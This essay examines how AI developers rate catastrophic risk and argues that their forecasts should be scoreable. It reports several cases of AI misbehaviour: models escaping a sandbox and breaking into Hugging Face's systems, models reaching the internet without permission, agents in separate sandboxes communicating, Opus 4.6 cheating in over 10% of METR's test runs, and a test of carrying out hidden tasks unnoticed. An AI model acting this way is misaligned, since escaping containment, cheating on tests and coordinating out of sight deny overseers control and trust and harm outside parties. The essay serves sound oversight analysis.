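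The five employees at Anthropic may have been the most useful critics, because they volunteered a view that most of their colleagues didn't share. Anthropic says they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more doubtful about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard. However, Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If it had also questioned some of the other eleven, it might have found misunderstandings that led people to understate the risk. A developer running such a survey should publish the first answers alongside the revised ones.

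### Ratings without probabilities

One reader may take "very low" to mean one chance in a thousand, while another takes it to mean one in twenty. If no catastrophe happens that year, both will think the rating was right. If Anthropic later changes the rating to "low", neither can tell whether the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

Anthropic made that change in August 2026, in a 186-page report (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). It raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It kept its "low" rating for automated research, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review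 of the report but had not done so (Zvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

A company can also change what counts as a serious risk. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give people trying to build such weapons significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may be a better guide to danger. But a forecaster who had predicted that a model would cross the old threshold by August could have judged the model's abilities correctly and still been wrong about what Anthropic would announce.

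Adding probabilities to a risk rating wouldn't be enough to test forecasts of catastrophes, because distinguishing a 0.01% chance from a 0.03% chance would take thousands of comparable cases. A company could instead score the smaller claims that support its rating. For example, before a release, Anthropic could predict how often the model would cheat in METR's test runs. On one set of long programming tasks, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. If Anthropic had forecast 2%, the error would have been a reason to doubt its other estimates, even though cheating on a test is far from a catastrophe.

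### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain them, and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI treats the incident as evidence that the risks of developing and testing models inside a company are growing.

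In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months earlier, in May, OpenAI said it assessed models it had released and, "in some cases", models in internal use, where the risk came from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI had therefore anticipated this kind of danger, but the framework covered only some internal use and did not estimate how likely the danger was.

OpenAI's assessment can't be scored because it includes no probability. If OpenAI had given such an incident a 1% chance for the year and a critic had given it 20%, the incident would have been strong evidence for the critic's forecast, though events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. Without a number, OpenAI can say it never ruled the incident out, while its critics call it complacent.

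According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission about two months before the disclosure. An OpenAI team later noticed that agents working on separate tasks in separate sandboxes were communicating. These warnings look alarming now because we know what followed. In May or June, they would have been among many odd things that models did in training. If a company sees 40 such anomalies in a year and one leads to a break-in, each anomaly on its own justifies a forecast of about 2.5% that a break-in will follow.

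The warnings probably should have raised the forecast at the time, because a model reaching the internet shows that one barrier can fail. OpenAI could have asked staff each month for the probability that a model would reach an outside system without permission during the next three months. Comparing the forecasts from before and after the first warning would now show whether anyone had reacted, without relying on memory.

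### An unnoticed gap at Anthropic

Anthropic's August report disclosed that for eleven months the company hadn't noticed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. The Next Web reports that 133 million chats with contractors ran without the filters against biological weapons. Anthropic then raised its rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, although rud.is notes that the new rating was still no higher than "low".

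The original rating may have been roughly right. Contractors are a small and fairly well-known group compared with the public, so the missing filters might have added little danger. But Anthropic had based the rating on the understanding that its safeguards were working, which was partly false. Such a claim is much easier to check than a forecast of a biological attack is to score, and the check doesn't depend on hindsight. In February, someone could have asked how likely it was that the filters covered all traffic, then checked whether they did.

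METR wouldn't have caught the gap, because its review of the February report left out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even a reviewer of those sections could have examined the argument closely without learning that a filter was off. Critics are therefore more useful here if they can test the safeguards as well as dispute the reasoning. In March METR had recommended testing some of Anthropic's other checks, including its monitoring of Claude's coding work, by trying to get past them.

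### Assuming the worst

Some people would rather have developers plan for the worst case than wait for accurate probabilities. The case for this is strongest when the harm is irreversible, because a developer can't learn from its first mistake. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it had only preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards.

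Suppose delaying a release by a month costs the developer $5 million, and the release could cause irreversible harm that the developer values at $10 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the work done in that month lowers the chance of the harm by more than 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small reduction, so it may be reasonable to delay when the evidence is unclear.

The objection to this reasoning is that it makes almost any product look too dangerous if a critic can pick the numbers. If the analyst thinks the extra month would lower the chance by 0.01 points, and a critic assuming the worst says 0.1, they will reach opposite decisions, and nobody can tell from past releases who is right. Delay also has drawbacks beyond lost sales. OpenAI said that its stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing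 needed for the model activity it covered. Many tasks remained paused until the company could move them to safer systems, and it prioritized safety research in the move, presumably because the pause had delayed that too.

An estimate intended as a worst case may be too low or too high. Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention, and gave it a private place to reason so that the result would be close to an upper limit. METR thought that further training could raise the score, in which case the estimate would be too low for a better-trained model. Anthropic then told METR about problems with the experiment which meant that the model it tested had probably done worse than reported.

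Aviation regulators apply extreme caution to the limit they set rather than to engineers' estimates of the risk. As Murray and colleagues point out, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers don't yet have the failure data to show that they meet such a limit. They could still set one, give their best estimate of the risk with a range, and use any delay to narrow the range. A two-week pause doesn't change the risk of a release if nobody runs a new test or repairs a safeguard during that time.
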